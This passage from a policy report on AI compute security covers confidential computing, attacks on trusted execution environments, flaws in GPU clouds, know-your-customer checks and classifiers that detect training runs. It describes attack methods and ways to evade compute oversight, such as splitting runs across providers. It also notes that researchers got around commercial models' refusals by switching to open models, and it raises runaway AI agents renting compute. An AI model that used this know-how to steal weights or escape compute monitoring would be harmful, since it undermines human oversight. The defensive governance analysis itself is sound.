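The group behind the draft wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to put it into effect within six months. It has started with the items that take longest to put in place, such as buildings and chip designs.

Cost estimates for SL5 are rough. A proposal from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts full-scale SL5 facilities at tens of billions of dollars. Jeffrey guessed in 2024 that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, after perhaps five years of research. According to both sources, companies are unlikely to pay for it unprompted, because a company that spends this much would fall behind rivals that don't.

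RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that SL5 facilities can be built now with proven technology, provided they only run already trained models. Data would pass through one-way links, the software would stay fixed and few people could enter. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions make them unsuitable for most other work.

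Those restrictions also make SL5 a poor standard for secured compute in general. An online shop can't use a cloud that has no connection to the internet. Ordinary customers need a provider that keeps out criminals and other customers, which corresponds to SL2 or SL3, and only the holders of the most dangerous weights need more. Even that modest standard would have to be written to suit AI. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the most common security standards were not designed for AI training. For instance, they contain little about the snapshots of a model that developers save during a training run, each of which is a portable copy of the weights. In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published a draft analysis of such gaps, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026).

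### Where laboratories and providers stand

Laboratories don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have to guess. In February 2024 Jeffrey, who used to work on security at Anthropic, put most of them between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some far behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts frontier companies broadly at SL3. If these guesses are right, the laboratories have gained about half a level in two years.

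Even SL3 may be too high a rating. According to the same essay, an unauthorised group used an outside contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day of the model's limited release. Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking ability. The group got to use the model, which is less serious than stealing its weights, but SL3 is meant to prevent misuse of an insider's access.

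The evidence about smaller GPU clouds is better. Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers, looking only for publicly known flaws. On some clusters they could see information about other customers, including banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency. The worst cluster ran software more than two years out of date. The researchers took an afternoon to build a working attack there that ran their own code on another customer's machines. They acted as both customers in this test, with the provider's agreement. Every provider either fixed the flaws or confirmed in writing that it was fixing them.

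Several of these clouds would struggle to meet SL2, which requires frequent software updates. SL2 also includes rewards for people who report flaws, and Nanos and colleagues know of only one smaller GPU cloud, Together, that pays them. The hyperscalers run larger reward programmes, and Microsoft and Google pay six-figure sums for the most serious flaws. Even so, one version of Microsoft's cloud had an Nvidia driver older than the minimum safe version, though another version passed checks on four pieces of software.

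Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that ordinary measures stop opportunists but not experts, and the part about experts still holds. RAND researchers believed that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. If laboratories are at SL3 in 2026, they remain exposed to such states.

The claim about opportunists now holds only for providers that take the ordinary measures. Where they don't, an attacker needs little more than a public list of known flaws and time to work through it, and AI reduces the time needed. Nanos and colleagues wrote some of their test attacks with the help of freely downloadable models, after the leading commercial ones refused. They also looked for a surge in newly reported flaws since AI became good at finding them, and found no significant change in most of the statistics. So far, AI has probably sped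 up attacks on neglected systems more than it has weakened well-kept ones, though the break-in at Hugging Face is a reason not to rely on that.

### How confidential computing works

Encryption usually protects data in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt data to work on it. At that point the provider's staff, or an intruder who controls the machine, can read a customer's prompts and weights. A trusted execution environment is a part of the chip that prevents this. It encrypts data before writing it to memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains. Even the operating system and the hypervisor can read only the encrypted version. Confidential computing means running whole workloads in such an environment.

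An AI server's central processors (CPUs) and AI chips both need protection. Intel and AMD build trusted execution environments, called TDX and SEV-SNP respectively, into their CPUs. Nvidia's recent GPUs extend this protection to the AI chip and encrypt the links between chips.

The customer is usually far away and needs evidence that the protection is on before sending anything valuable. Attestation supplies it:

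1. During production, the manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip. Nobody can read the key out in normal use, and the manufacturer vouches for the public key that matches it.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware measures the software by computing a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
3. The customer sends a random number. The chip returns a report containing that number, the fingerprints and its own identity, signed with a key that traces back to the fused one. The random number shows that the report is new and not a recording.
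4. The customer checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer, then compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects. With Intel and Nvidia hardware there are two reports to check, one for the CPU and one for the GPU.
5. If everything matches, the customer's key server releases the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only the protected environment can open.

A provider that loads altered software fails at the fourth step and is left with an encrypted file. Attestation establishes which software a machine has loaded. A program with a security hole still produces a valid report, so the customer has to judge the software's quality separately.

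A customer could also use attestation to prove to a regulator that it has followed a rule. But confidential computing hides criminal workloads from the provider as well as legitimate ones, so the provider has to rely on customer checks and on what it can observe from outside the workload, such as the number of chip-hours used.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the next step in protecting weights, but it was not ready for routine use. In a later survey by an industry consortium and the research firm IDC, 18% of organisations were using it in production and another 57% were piloting it, according to VentureBeat.

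### What it costs in speed

The price depends heavily on how well engineers set up the software. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on one server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, switching the protection on and off and changing nothing else. They work for a company called Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in low figures, but they report the bad results as well:

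| Workload on B200 GPUs | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, well configured | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Inference with standard or unsuitable settings | 30–40% |

Calculations run at full speed, and the delay comes from communication between the CPU and the GPU. Each instruction from the CPU to the GPU passes through an encrypted channel and takes about 16 microseconds, compared with 3.5 without protection. In one test, a step in generating text needed about 181 instructions, and protection made the step 2.4 times slower. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the instructions so that the GPU could run them all from a single command, the slowdown fell to 4%.

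The hardware also has to encrypt traffic between GPUs, and bundling doesn't help with that. Training involves a lot of this traffic, so its overhead is higher. Asad and Grunseid measured only GPUs within a single server, and they expect traffic between servers to be harder to protect efficiently. Frontier training uses thousands of linked machines, so its overhead could be well above 13%.

Tests on an older chip gave less favourable results for inference. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) ran two mid-sized models on a single H100 rented from Google's cloud. Protection cut total output by 15% for one model and 17.5% for the other. A provider would need about 18% or 21% more GPUs to produce the same output. The first word of an answer also took 22% to 28% longer to arrive.

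Wang and colleagues didn't trace the cause, so it is hard to say how much they would have gained from better settings. Their figures fall between those for the good and bad configurations on the B200, which suggests that software accounts for some of the gap. A provider with skilled engineers can probably offer protected inference while losing only a few per cent of its capacity, but one that uses the standard settings may lose a third.

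### Attacks on the protected environment

In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that defeats the latest protections from Intel and AMD. Using equipment that costs about $1,000, the attacker places a small device between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing through. The encryption always turns the same data into the same scrambled text, which lets the attacker work out secrets from the pattern. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must also have taken control of the operating system's core.

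Two similar attacks published shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on the current type and can extract the keys that sign attestation reports. SecurityWeek reports that it also undermines Nvidia's GPUs, because their attestation relies on the protected environment in the CPU. Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix, according to SC Media. Chip makers generally don't promise to prevent physical attacks, and Thiergart and colleagues list this among the gaps between today's chips and SL5. RAND's guide to the technology repeats a vendor's statement that such environments are tamper-proof against physical access, but this claim no longer holds.

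Confidential computing still adds protection against remote intruders and other customers, who can't attack it by inserting a device into a server. A dishonest provider, a bribed technician or a government that seizes the building can do so, and the protection against them is only as good as the guards, cameras and rules about who may open a machine.

An attacker who steals the signing key from one machine can use it to produce a valid report for another that has no protection at all. A customer who checks only that a genuine chip signed the report can't tell whether that chip is in a guarded data centre or in the attacker's possession. To find out, the customer would need a list of the chips in the provider's buildings, and would have to trust the provider to keep it accurate.

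Some attacks need no physical access. A side channel leaks information indirectly, for example through how long a calculation takes or how it uses memory. A customer who shares a processor with someone else may be able to pick up these signals. Unmitigated Risk lists several flaws in trusted execution environments since 2023, including HyperTheft, which extracts model weights from patterns in encrypted memory. Nvidia restricts precise timers and disables performance-tracing tools on protected GPUs to reduce such leaks. RAND's experts differed widely on how practical side channels are for real attackers. Renting a whole machine removes most of the risk because no other customer shares the processor, but small customers often can't afford it.

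### One fault in many clouds

Large providers can spread the cost of a good security team over millions of chips. They can find flaws themselves, pay others to report them and repair every machine from one place. But because the machines are set up alike, one mistake can expose all of them at once.

A single software flaw can affect many clouds. Many use the Nvidia Container Toolkit to give containers access to GPUs. In July 2025 the security company Wiz described a flaw in the toolkit that allowed a malicious container to take control of the machine it ran on, along with other customers' data and models there. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* calls the flaw a systemic risk and gives its severity as 9.0 out of 10. *A critical flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit allows AI container escapes* (Çıtak, 2025) reports Wiz's estimate that about 37% of cloud environments were vulnerable.

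Nvidia released a corrected version, but Nanos and colleagues still found the flaw at several providers nine months to a year later. Some of those providers ran each container inside a virtual machine, so the testers gained control of only that virtual machine and would have needed a second flaw to get further.

Moving customers from one big provider to fifty small ones wouldn't have avoided this fault, because small clouds run the same Nvidia software as large ones. Fifty companies would have had to install the patch, and some would have done it late. Nvidia has a programme for warning providers about flaws before they become public, and a provider with a proper security team is better placed to act on the warning.

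A fault in a provider's own systems affects only that provider, but the larger the provider, the greater the potential damage. An attacker who gained control of the network through which Google manages its quarter of the world's AI compute could do far more damage than one who breached any neocloud.

In the previous section's example, raising the secured share from 60% to 80% cut *m* from 0.46% to 0.28%. If a shared fault occasionally puts 10% of all secured compute within attackers' reach, *m* rises to 6.4% with 60% secured and 8.2% with 80% secured while the fault lasts. Over a year, the larger secured share is worse if the fault is open for more than about 33 days. If the fault makes secured compute only as easy to reach as the rest, the larger share is never worse.

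A hijacking of that size would be hard to miss, so 33 days would give a well-run provider plenty of time to cut the intruders off. The year-old flaw in the container toolkit suggests that some other providers would not act that quickly.

Good average security is less reassuring for model weights, because an attacker who copies a model during a single week of weak security keeps it for good. Each provider that hosts the model is also another place to steal it from. A developer therefore has reason to store its weights at very few sites, even though a break-in at any one of them would be a disaster.

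A large provider can limit damage by dividing its machines into parts, each with its own management network and keys, and by trying updates on a few servers first. At one of the clouds that Nanos and colleagues tested, a single key held by the provider gave full control of every machine in the cluster.

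## Checking who the customer is

A know-your-customer check establishes who a customer is and who ultimately owns or controls it. It is a provider's main defence against criminals who rent its machines under false names. In the formula for *m*, good checks lower *p*<sub>s</sub>, the part of secured compute that malicious users can obtain.

Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small cloud providers and found that they collect names, card details, network addresses and sometimes government-issued identity documents, mostly to send bills and prevent fraud. Customers can fake much of this information. Providers tend to know more reliably how much a customer uses, because customers can hardly fake which machines they rented or for how many hours when the bill depends on it.

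### From the sign-up form to the owner

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is a proposed rule that describes such a check in detail. It would apply to American companies that rent out any computing infrastructure, with or without AI chips. Each provider would write its own identification programme, subject to minimum standards.

The provider would first ask every applicant for a name, address, email address, telephone number, and the means and source of payment. It would also record the IP addresses the customer connects from. The Department left out national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

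The provider then works out whether the applicant is foreign, since the rule requires verification only for foreign customers. This is a weak point, because a foreign criminal who passes for an American skips the rest of the check. The Department asked the public whether the data would let providers distinguish foreign customers from American ones.

To verify a foreign customer, the provider could use documents, other evidence or both. It would have to reach a "reasonable belief" about the customer's true identity, and it could be stricter with riskier accounts. If verification failed, the provider could refuse the account, or allow some access under extra monitoring while it tried to verify the customer again. The programme would also need a way for honest customers who fail the check to resolve the problem.

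When the customer is a company, the provider has to identify its beneficial owners, which the rule defines as individuals who exercise substantial control over the company or hold at least 25% of it. If five partners hold 20% each, none of them meets the ownership test, so the provider has to find out who controls the company, which is harder than checking ownership shares.

Resellers rent machines from a provider and rent them out again. American resellers would have the same duties as providers. A foreign reseller would need a customer identification programme of the same standard. An American provider that learned that a foreign reseller wasn't running one would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The provider would hold a copy of the reseller's written programme but wouldn't necessarily know who the reseller's customers were. The Department couldn't estimate how many foreign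 resellers exist, because providers treat the number as a business secret.

Providers would keep a record of the evidence, and of how they checked it, until two years after the account was last used or closed. Every year they would certify that their programme was up to date and tell the Department how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer. They would also report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The Department planned to define such models later, possibly by the compute used to train them.

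### Closer checks above a threshold

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed much stricter checks on far fewer customers. The checks would start at a threshold of total operations, initially around the amount used to train GPT-4. A provider can calculate a customer's total from the chip-hours it bills. Two months later, Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, supported the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in Executive Order 14110 as a starting point.

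Most customers large enough to reach the threshold negotiate with a sales team, so the provider knows about them in advance. For customers who grow gradually, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached 100% without passing the check would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because frontier developers use many times more compute than anyone else.

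Above the threshold, the provider would ask for:

- proof of incorporation and a list of directors, senior managers and board members
- each beneficial owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number
- a general account of what the compute is for, and details of anyone who will sublet it.

The provider would check these answers against government registers and watch for signs that contradict them, such as usage that looks like training when the customer said it would only run finished models. It would tell the government about customers who fit a high-risk profile, such as a company on a sanctions list, a customer whose funding is unclear, or one that wants far more compute than leading models need. For the hardest cases, Heim and colleagues point to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks do on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence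 report.

Egan and Heim also want providers to confirm that each customer is a genuine legal entity, so that a runaway AI agent can't rent machines. This check would stop an agent that applies in its own name, but not one that uses a company that a person registered, unless the provider also investigates who runs the company.

A customer could try to stay below the threshold by splitting a project among several providers. To catch this, Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies compare customer lists and learn only which names appear on both. They also want providers to report every six months how much compute they rent to each region, so the government can spot a sudden rise in smaller purchases. American competition law may limit what rival companies can share, so both ideas would need careful legal design.

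Microsoft had called for know-your-customer rules in May 2023, in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. It expanded the idea to "KY3C", under which developers of powerful models would know the cloud their models run on, the customers who use them and the content they produce. Egan and Heim saw Microsoft's support as useful goodwill. The newsletter Interconnected pointed out that big providers already do this kind of compliance work for their banking clients and would gain an advantage over smaller rivals. That advantage would hurt competition, but it would raise *c* if the big providers also met the standard for secured compute.

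### What banks' experience suggests

The Commerce Department's check follows a model from banking. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) explains that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress required banks to collect and verify their customers' identities. Banks also have to monitor accounts and report suspicious activity.

All this is expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on financial-crime compliance in 2022. The Commerce Department's highest estimate of the cost of its cloud rule is $171.7 million a year, less than half a percent of the American figure. Providers would have much less to do than banks, since they wouldn't have to inspect each customer's transactions.

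It is hard to say whether the banks' money is well spent. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That is a poor result, but the figure leaves out criminals who were deterred or had to pay more to move their money. Those effects matter more than seizures for compute, because a check succeeds when it keeps a malicious user from getting the machines.

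From 1972 to 1985, according to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the rules requiring banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and few banks followed them. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers also became more evasive, splitting their money into smaller sums to stay under the threshold, a practice known as structuring that Congress later made a crime. A published compute threshold would likewise encourage customers to split their computing into smaller amounts.

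Companies with hidden owners are another old problem. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients. Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% didn't ask for any. Someone who gets a company from one of these firms can show a cloud provider genuine registration papers without ever having proved who they are.

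Egan and Heim hoped that a new American register of company owners, due to start in January 2024, would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting to the register. The Treasury also expects to propose a revised customer due diligence rule for banks in spring 2027, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026).

There are far fewer large compute providers than banks, and they can cut a customer off in the middle of a job. But a provider that misjudges a customer at sign-up will find it harder than a bank to notice the mistake later. A bank can see the sender, recipient and amount of a suspicious payment, while a provider sees mainly how many machines the customer is using and how busy they are.

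### Attempts to make checks compulsory

President Trump signed the first American order on the subject, Executive Order 13984, on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. It was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers for an attack, then moved to others before investigators could trace them. They often rented through resellers who kept no record of their identities. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers.

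The Department asked for comments that September and received 21. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added the reports on AI training and the duties for foreign resellers. The Department combined the two orders in its proposed rule of January 2024 and took comments until the end of April.

The rule never took effect. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI-training reports but left the 2021 order in place. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still described the rule as proposed. A year later, Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* reported that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers, even though both administrations had proposed one.

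California came closer to a law aimed specifically at AI. Its Senate Bill 1047 would have covered clusters able to perform at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at peak speed. The operator's duties would have begun when a customer used enough compute to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, at a cost above $100 million. The operator would then have had to obtain the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's work.

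Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, the frontier AI law he signed a year later, places no such duties on cluster operators.

American providers have some indirect duties. They can't serve people or companies under sanctions, and Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that the government expects data centres to carry out due diligence in exchange for access to controlled chips. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the developers of large models but doesn't require their cloud providers to identify them. China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017 goes further and requires real names for many network services. Large Chinese clouds such as Alibaba's ask customers to register under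 their real identity before they rent servers in mainland China.

### Shenzhen University's rented chips

American export rules barred Chinese buyers from purchasing Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, but Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used both remotely through Amazon's cloud. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the case came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese public procurement papers. Reuters reported in August 2024 that the university had paid 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) through an intermediary for an unspecified project.

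The arrangement was probably legal. Export rules covered shipping the chips but, as Heim and Egan had noted the year before, didn't stop Chinese organisations from renting them. An identity check would have told Amazon who the customer was, provided the intermediary did its job, but Amazon would have had no duty to refuse the university. Blocking the rental would also have required a list of barred customers that included the university.

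A high threshold would have missed the university. At $2 per H100-hour, far below Amazon's list price at the time, $28,000 buys 14,000 chip-hours. At peak speed that is about 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousandth of a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. Even the export rule of November 2026, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), applies only when a data centre provides companies based in China and certain other countries with computing power equal to roughly 750 H100s in total.

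### Everyone, or only the largest customers

Critics objected that the Commerce Department's proposal would cost too much, that it would intrude on honest customers, and that criminals would get around it.

The Department estimated that each check would take an employee 20 minutes and cost about $39 per account. Its estimate of the total cost ranges from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year, mainly because it didn't know how many companies or accounts the rule would affect. The lowest figure is based on 20 companies opening 100 relevant accounts each, or 2,000 in the whole country, which is hard to believe when Amazon alone has millions of customers. The highest is based on 1.8 million new accounts at 1,837 companies, most of which probably don't rent out servers. About 42% of the highest figure is for checking customers, and another 42% is for updating the written programmes.

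The intrusion affects Americans too, because a provider has to collect data from everyone to find out who is foreign. The industry group i2Coalition raised this objection in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). Some foreign customers might prefer to move to a provider outside the United States. If that provider did no checks, the rule would have moved honest customers away from secured compute.

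The more serious objection is that customers can lie about who they are. In the first round of comments, some people told the Department that skilled hackers would avoid identity verification. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, shared the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but found the proposed measures ineffective. A 20-minute check will stop someone who makes up a name, so an impostor would have to buy a real person's documents, but it will rarely stop someone who has done so.

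Egan and Heim propose concentrating checks on the largest customers. A provider can afford to spend days investigating a customer whose contract is worth tens of millions of dollars, and few honest people have to hand over their details. A false identity is also much harder to keep up through a long negotiation with a sales team. For frontier developers, this approach answers the objections about cost, privacy and false identities fairly well.

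It does much less about malicious users, most of whom would stay far below the threshold. The table's figures are based on chips running at peak speed, which is faster than they would run in practice.

| Use of compute | Operations | Share of a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training the original AlphaFold | 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.0001% |
| Eight H100s for a week | 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.01% |
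| Shenzhen University's budget, at $2 per H100-hour | 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.1% |
| 1,000 H100s for a year | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 63% |

A thousand H100s could run perhaps thirty copies of a large model continuously. At $2 per chip-hour, they would cost $17.5 million a year, and the provider would get its first warning after more than nine months. The warning would come only if inference counts towards the total, which Egan and Heim leave open because their scheme is about developing models. They also accept that some less advanced models already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and that other safeguards would have to address those concerns.

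Interconnected argues that a compute threshold is the wrong trigger, because the government would want to know if a terrorist organisation ran even a tiny workload on American AI chips. It proposes that providers continuously compare their whole customer list with government blacklists, and report any unknown new customer who suddenly starts using AI chips. Software can do the comparison at little cost, but the reporting rule would produce a report for almost every start-up.

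Egan and Heim themselves mention a compromise, with light checks for everybody and full due diligence above the threshold. The light checks matter more than the threshold for keeping out malicious users, but they don't have to cover every customer. At $2 per chip-hour, renting eight H100s for a week costs roughly $2,700, and a $39 check adds about 1.5% to that. For someone who rents one chip for an hour, the check costs about twenty times as much as the rental.

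Exempting the smallest customers would weaken oversight very little, since three high-end gaming cards from a shop roughly match one H100. Matching eight H100s takes about 24 cards, which are harder to buy, power and link together, so eight H100s is a more sensible threshold for light checks. The provider would have to add up everything a customer rents, or a group that wanted eight chips could avoid the checks by opening eight accounts.

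## Measuring how much compute a customer uses and for what kind of work

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer or workload has used. A provider already does this when it adds up everything a customer rents. Workload classification means inferring what kind of job is running, such as training or inference, from signs like power draw and network traffic. A provider can do both without seeing the customer's code or data, so these are the least intrusive checks available once a customer has signed up.

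### Counting operations

The basic formula is:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. In training, it is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Take the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations from Executive Order 14110 and a training run of 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. An H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. (This is the "dense" figure, which doesn't assume that the chip can skip zeros.) At 34% utilisation, one chip performs:

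989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 7.776 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 0.34 ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations

Dividing 10<sup>26</sup> by this gives about 38,000 chips. Heim and colleagues put the number at around 60,000 for the same chip, period and utilisation, but don't show their calculation. Their figure would be consistent with a utilisation of about 22%. The difference matters because a customer with 45,000 H100s could cross the threshold in 90 days if it takes 38,000 chips, but not if it takes 60,000.

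Other assumptions move the answer just as much:

| Assumptions | H100s needed for 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 22% utilisation | 59,000 |
| 16-bit numbers, 34% utilisation | 38,000 |
| 16-bit numbers, 50% utilisation | 26,000 |
| 8-bit numbers, 34% utilisation | 19,000 |
| 16-bit numbers, 100% utilisation | 13,000 |

The word "utilisation" can be misleading. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of AI's power demands, says that utilisation often approaches 80% in large training runs. That probably refers to how much of the time the chips are busy, and a busy chip can still run far below its peak speed. Putting 80% into the formula would then underestimate the number of chips needed, giving only 16,000 H100s.

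Billing records show which chips a customer rented and for how long, but not how much of the chips' capacity the customer used. The provider can calculate an upper bound on the compute used by assuming 100% utilisation. The true total is lower, and the customer may have divided the rented time among several small training runs, a chatbot and some idle time. The upper bound also applies to each job, because no job can use more compute than the total.

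An upper bound is most useful for ruling out customers who could not have reached the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters (weights) on 16,384 H100s for 54 days. At peak 16-bit speed, those chips could have performed 7.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so billing records alone would place the run below the threshold. With 8-bit numbers, the bound doubles and exceeds the threshold, so the provider would have to find out more.

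A cloud provider could measure a customer's computing work directly. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they carry out, and the provider can also estimate operations from memory traffic or power draw. Power is a rough guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations. Even a perfect count would overstate the amount of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and a dishonest operator might pass off other work as this repetition.

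The same study also describes how accounting could help rule out a forbidden training run. A data-centre operator would show that most of its chip time went to permitted work, leaving too little for one. Slow links between groups of chips would support the operator's case, because chips that can't exchange data quickly can't take part in one large run, however efficient the permitted work was.

### Why the rate matters as well as the total

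A developer could split a training run equally among four providers, moving the partly trained weights to the next provider every 22 days. Each provider would count only 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a quarter of the total. But each would also see 38,000 H100s performing 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, a rate that few customers other than frontier developers need, so Heim and colleagues want providers to track both the total number of operations and the rate. The rate isn't enough by itself, since a customer might rent a huge cluster for an hour to run a weather model.

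Seferis and Fist (2026) turn this into a procedure in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They would set the rate limit so low that a developer who stayed under it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model, by which point it would be out of date. For 10<sup>26</sup> operations over three years, the limit is about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, or 3,100 H100s at 34% utilisation. To finish in 90 days without exceeding the limit at any provider, a developer would have to use 13 providers at once.

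Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. That looks optimistic, since SemiAnalysis tracks 209 GPU clouds, although many are small. The parts of a divided training run have to exchange updates, so Seferis and Fist suggest that providers look for large data transfers between jobs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that newer training methods need far less communication, and that providers will struggle to spot a divided run unless they share information.

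### Outward signs of training

In a typical large training run, all the chips process some data and then exchange results, so every copy of the model receives the same update. This cycle repeats about once a second. Power draw rises while the chips calculate and falls while they communicate, and network traffic varies over the same cycle. Inference is less regular because requests arrive at random and answers differ in length.

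The difference is large enough to affect how operators plan their power supply. A study cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) found that operators could safely oversubscribe the power supply by only about 3% for training, compared with 21% for inference. In training, the servers all reach peak power draw at the same time.

Heim and colleagues list the signals available to a provider and judge how easily a customer could alter them:

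| Signal | What it suggests | Do providers already collect it? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware rented | Tens of thousands of chips with fast links suggest large-scale training | Yes, to set up the machines | Hardly |
| Hours in use | Largest possible size of the job | Yes, for billing | Hardly |
| Power draw | How hard the chips work; its pattern over time may separate training from inference | Some do | Yes, at a substantial cost in efficiency |
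| Traffic between servers | Whether servers share a job, and how they divide it | Some do | Yes, perhaps at a substantial cost |
| Chip and memory utilisation | Steady in training, variable in inference | Some do | Yes, perhaps at a substantial cost |
| Counts of operations by number format | Low-precision numbers suggest AI rather than scientific computing | Rarely for one customer | Yes, perhaps at a moderate cost |

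The last two signals are hard to obtain when a customer rents a whole machine and controls all its software. The largest AI labs rent this way, so for the customers whose training runs matter most, a provider has to rely mainly on power and network traffic. Confidential computing has a similar effect, because Nvidia turns off performance-tracing tools on protected GPUs.

Heim and colleagues combine the signals in a four-step process:

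1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed. There may be only a few.
2. It runs or simulates known workloads on each configuration and records the signals. Providers with similar hardware could pool their data.
3. It uses these records to set simple thresholds or train a classifier, and tests the result.
4. When a customer asks for one of these configurations, the provider checks its identity and asks what the hardware is for. It then compares the answer with what the classifier finds, and investigates further if the result is unclear.

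The customer's declaration makes the last step easier because the provider only has to check whether a job looks like what the customer declared, rather than identify an unknown job. A false declaration also gives the provider a reason to close the account, whatever the job turns out to be.

### How well classifiers work

The best-known accuracy figure comes from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) released about a minute of GPU readings per job from a collection of 3,430 labelled jobs. The best models in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022) classified jobs in these data correctly more than 95% of the time. Heim and colleagues say the result covers ten model architectures (basic neural network designs), but the challenge has 26.

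The 95% result was for identifying the architecture that a job used, whereas a regulator would want to know whether the job was a large training run. Heim and colleagues give further reasons for caution. The researchers ran most of the labelled jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and tested few types and sizes of hardware. The signals will also change as developers adopt new chips and algorithms, so a provider would have to keep retraining its classifier.

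Later work has reduced some of these doubts. Jiang and colleagues studied a real Huawei cloud platform where the provider knew which machines each customer rented but not what ran on them. They recorded which GPUs exchanged data over the network and grouped those that did. From one minute of traffic on 2,880 GPUs, their system identified 19 separate training jobs, which the customers' teams confirmed. In another test, on five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it correctly inferred how each job divided its work between chips. These results don't show that a provider can tell training from inference, because the platform was for training.

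In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a classifier could distinguish training from other work. Each second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips report as standard, including power, temperature and memory use. Their 1,404 runs covered training, inference and other work such as cryptocurrency mining and video processing, on nine GPU models from a laptop chip to the B200. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. When tested on a GPU model left out of its training data, it was at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised jobs.

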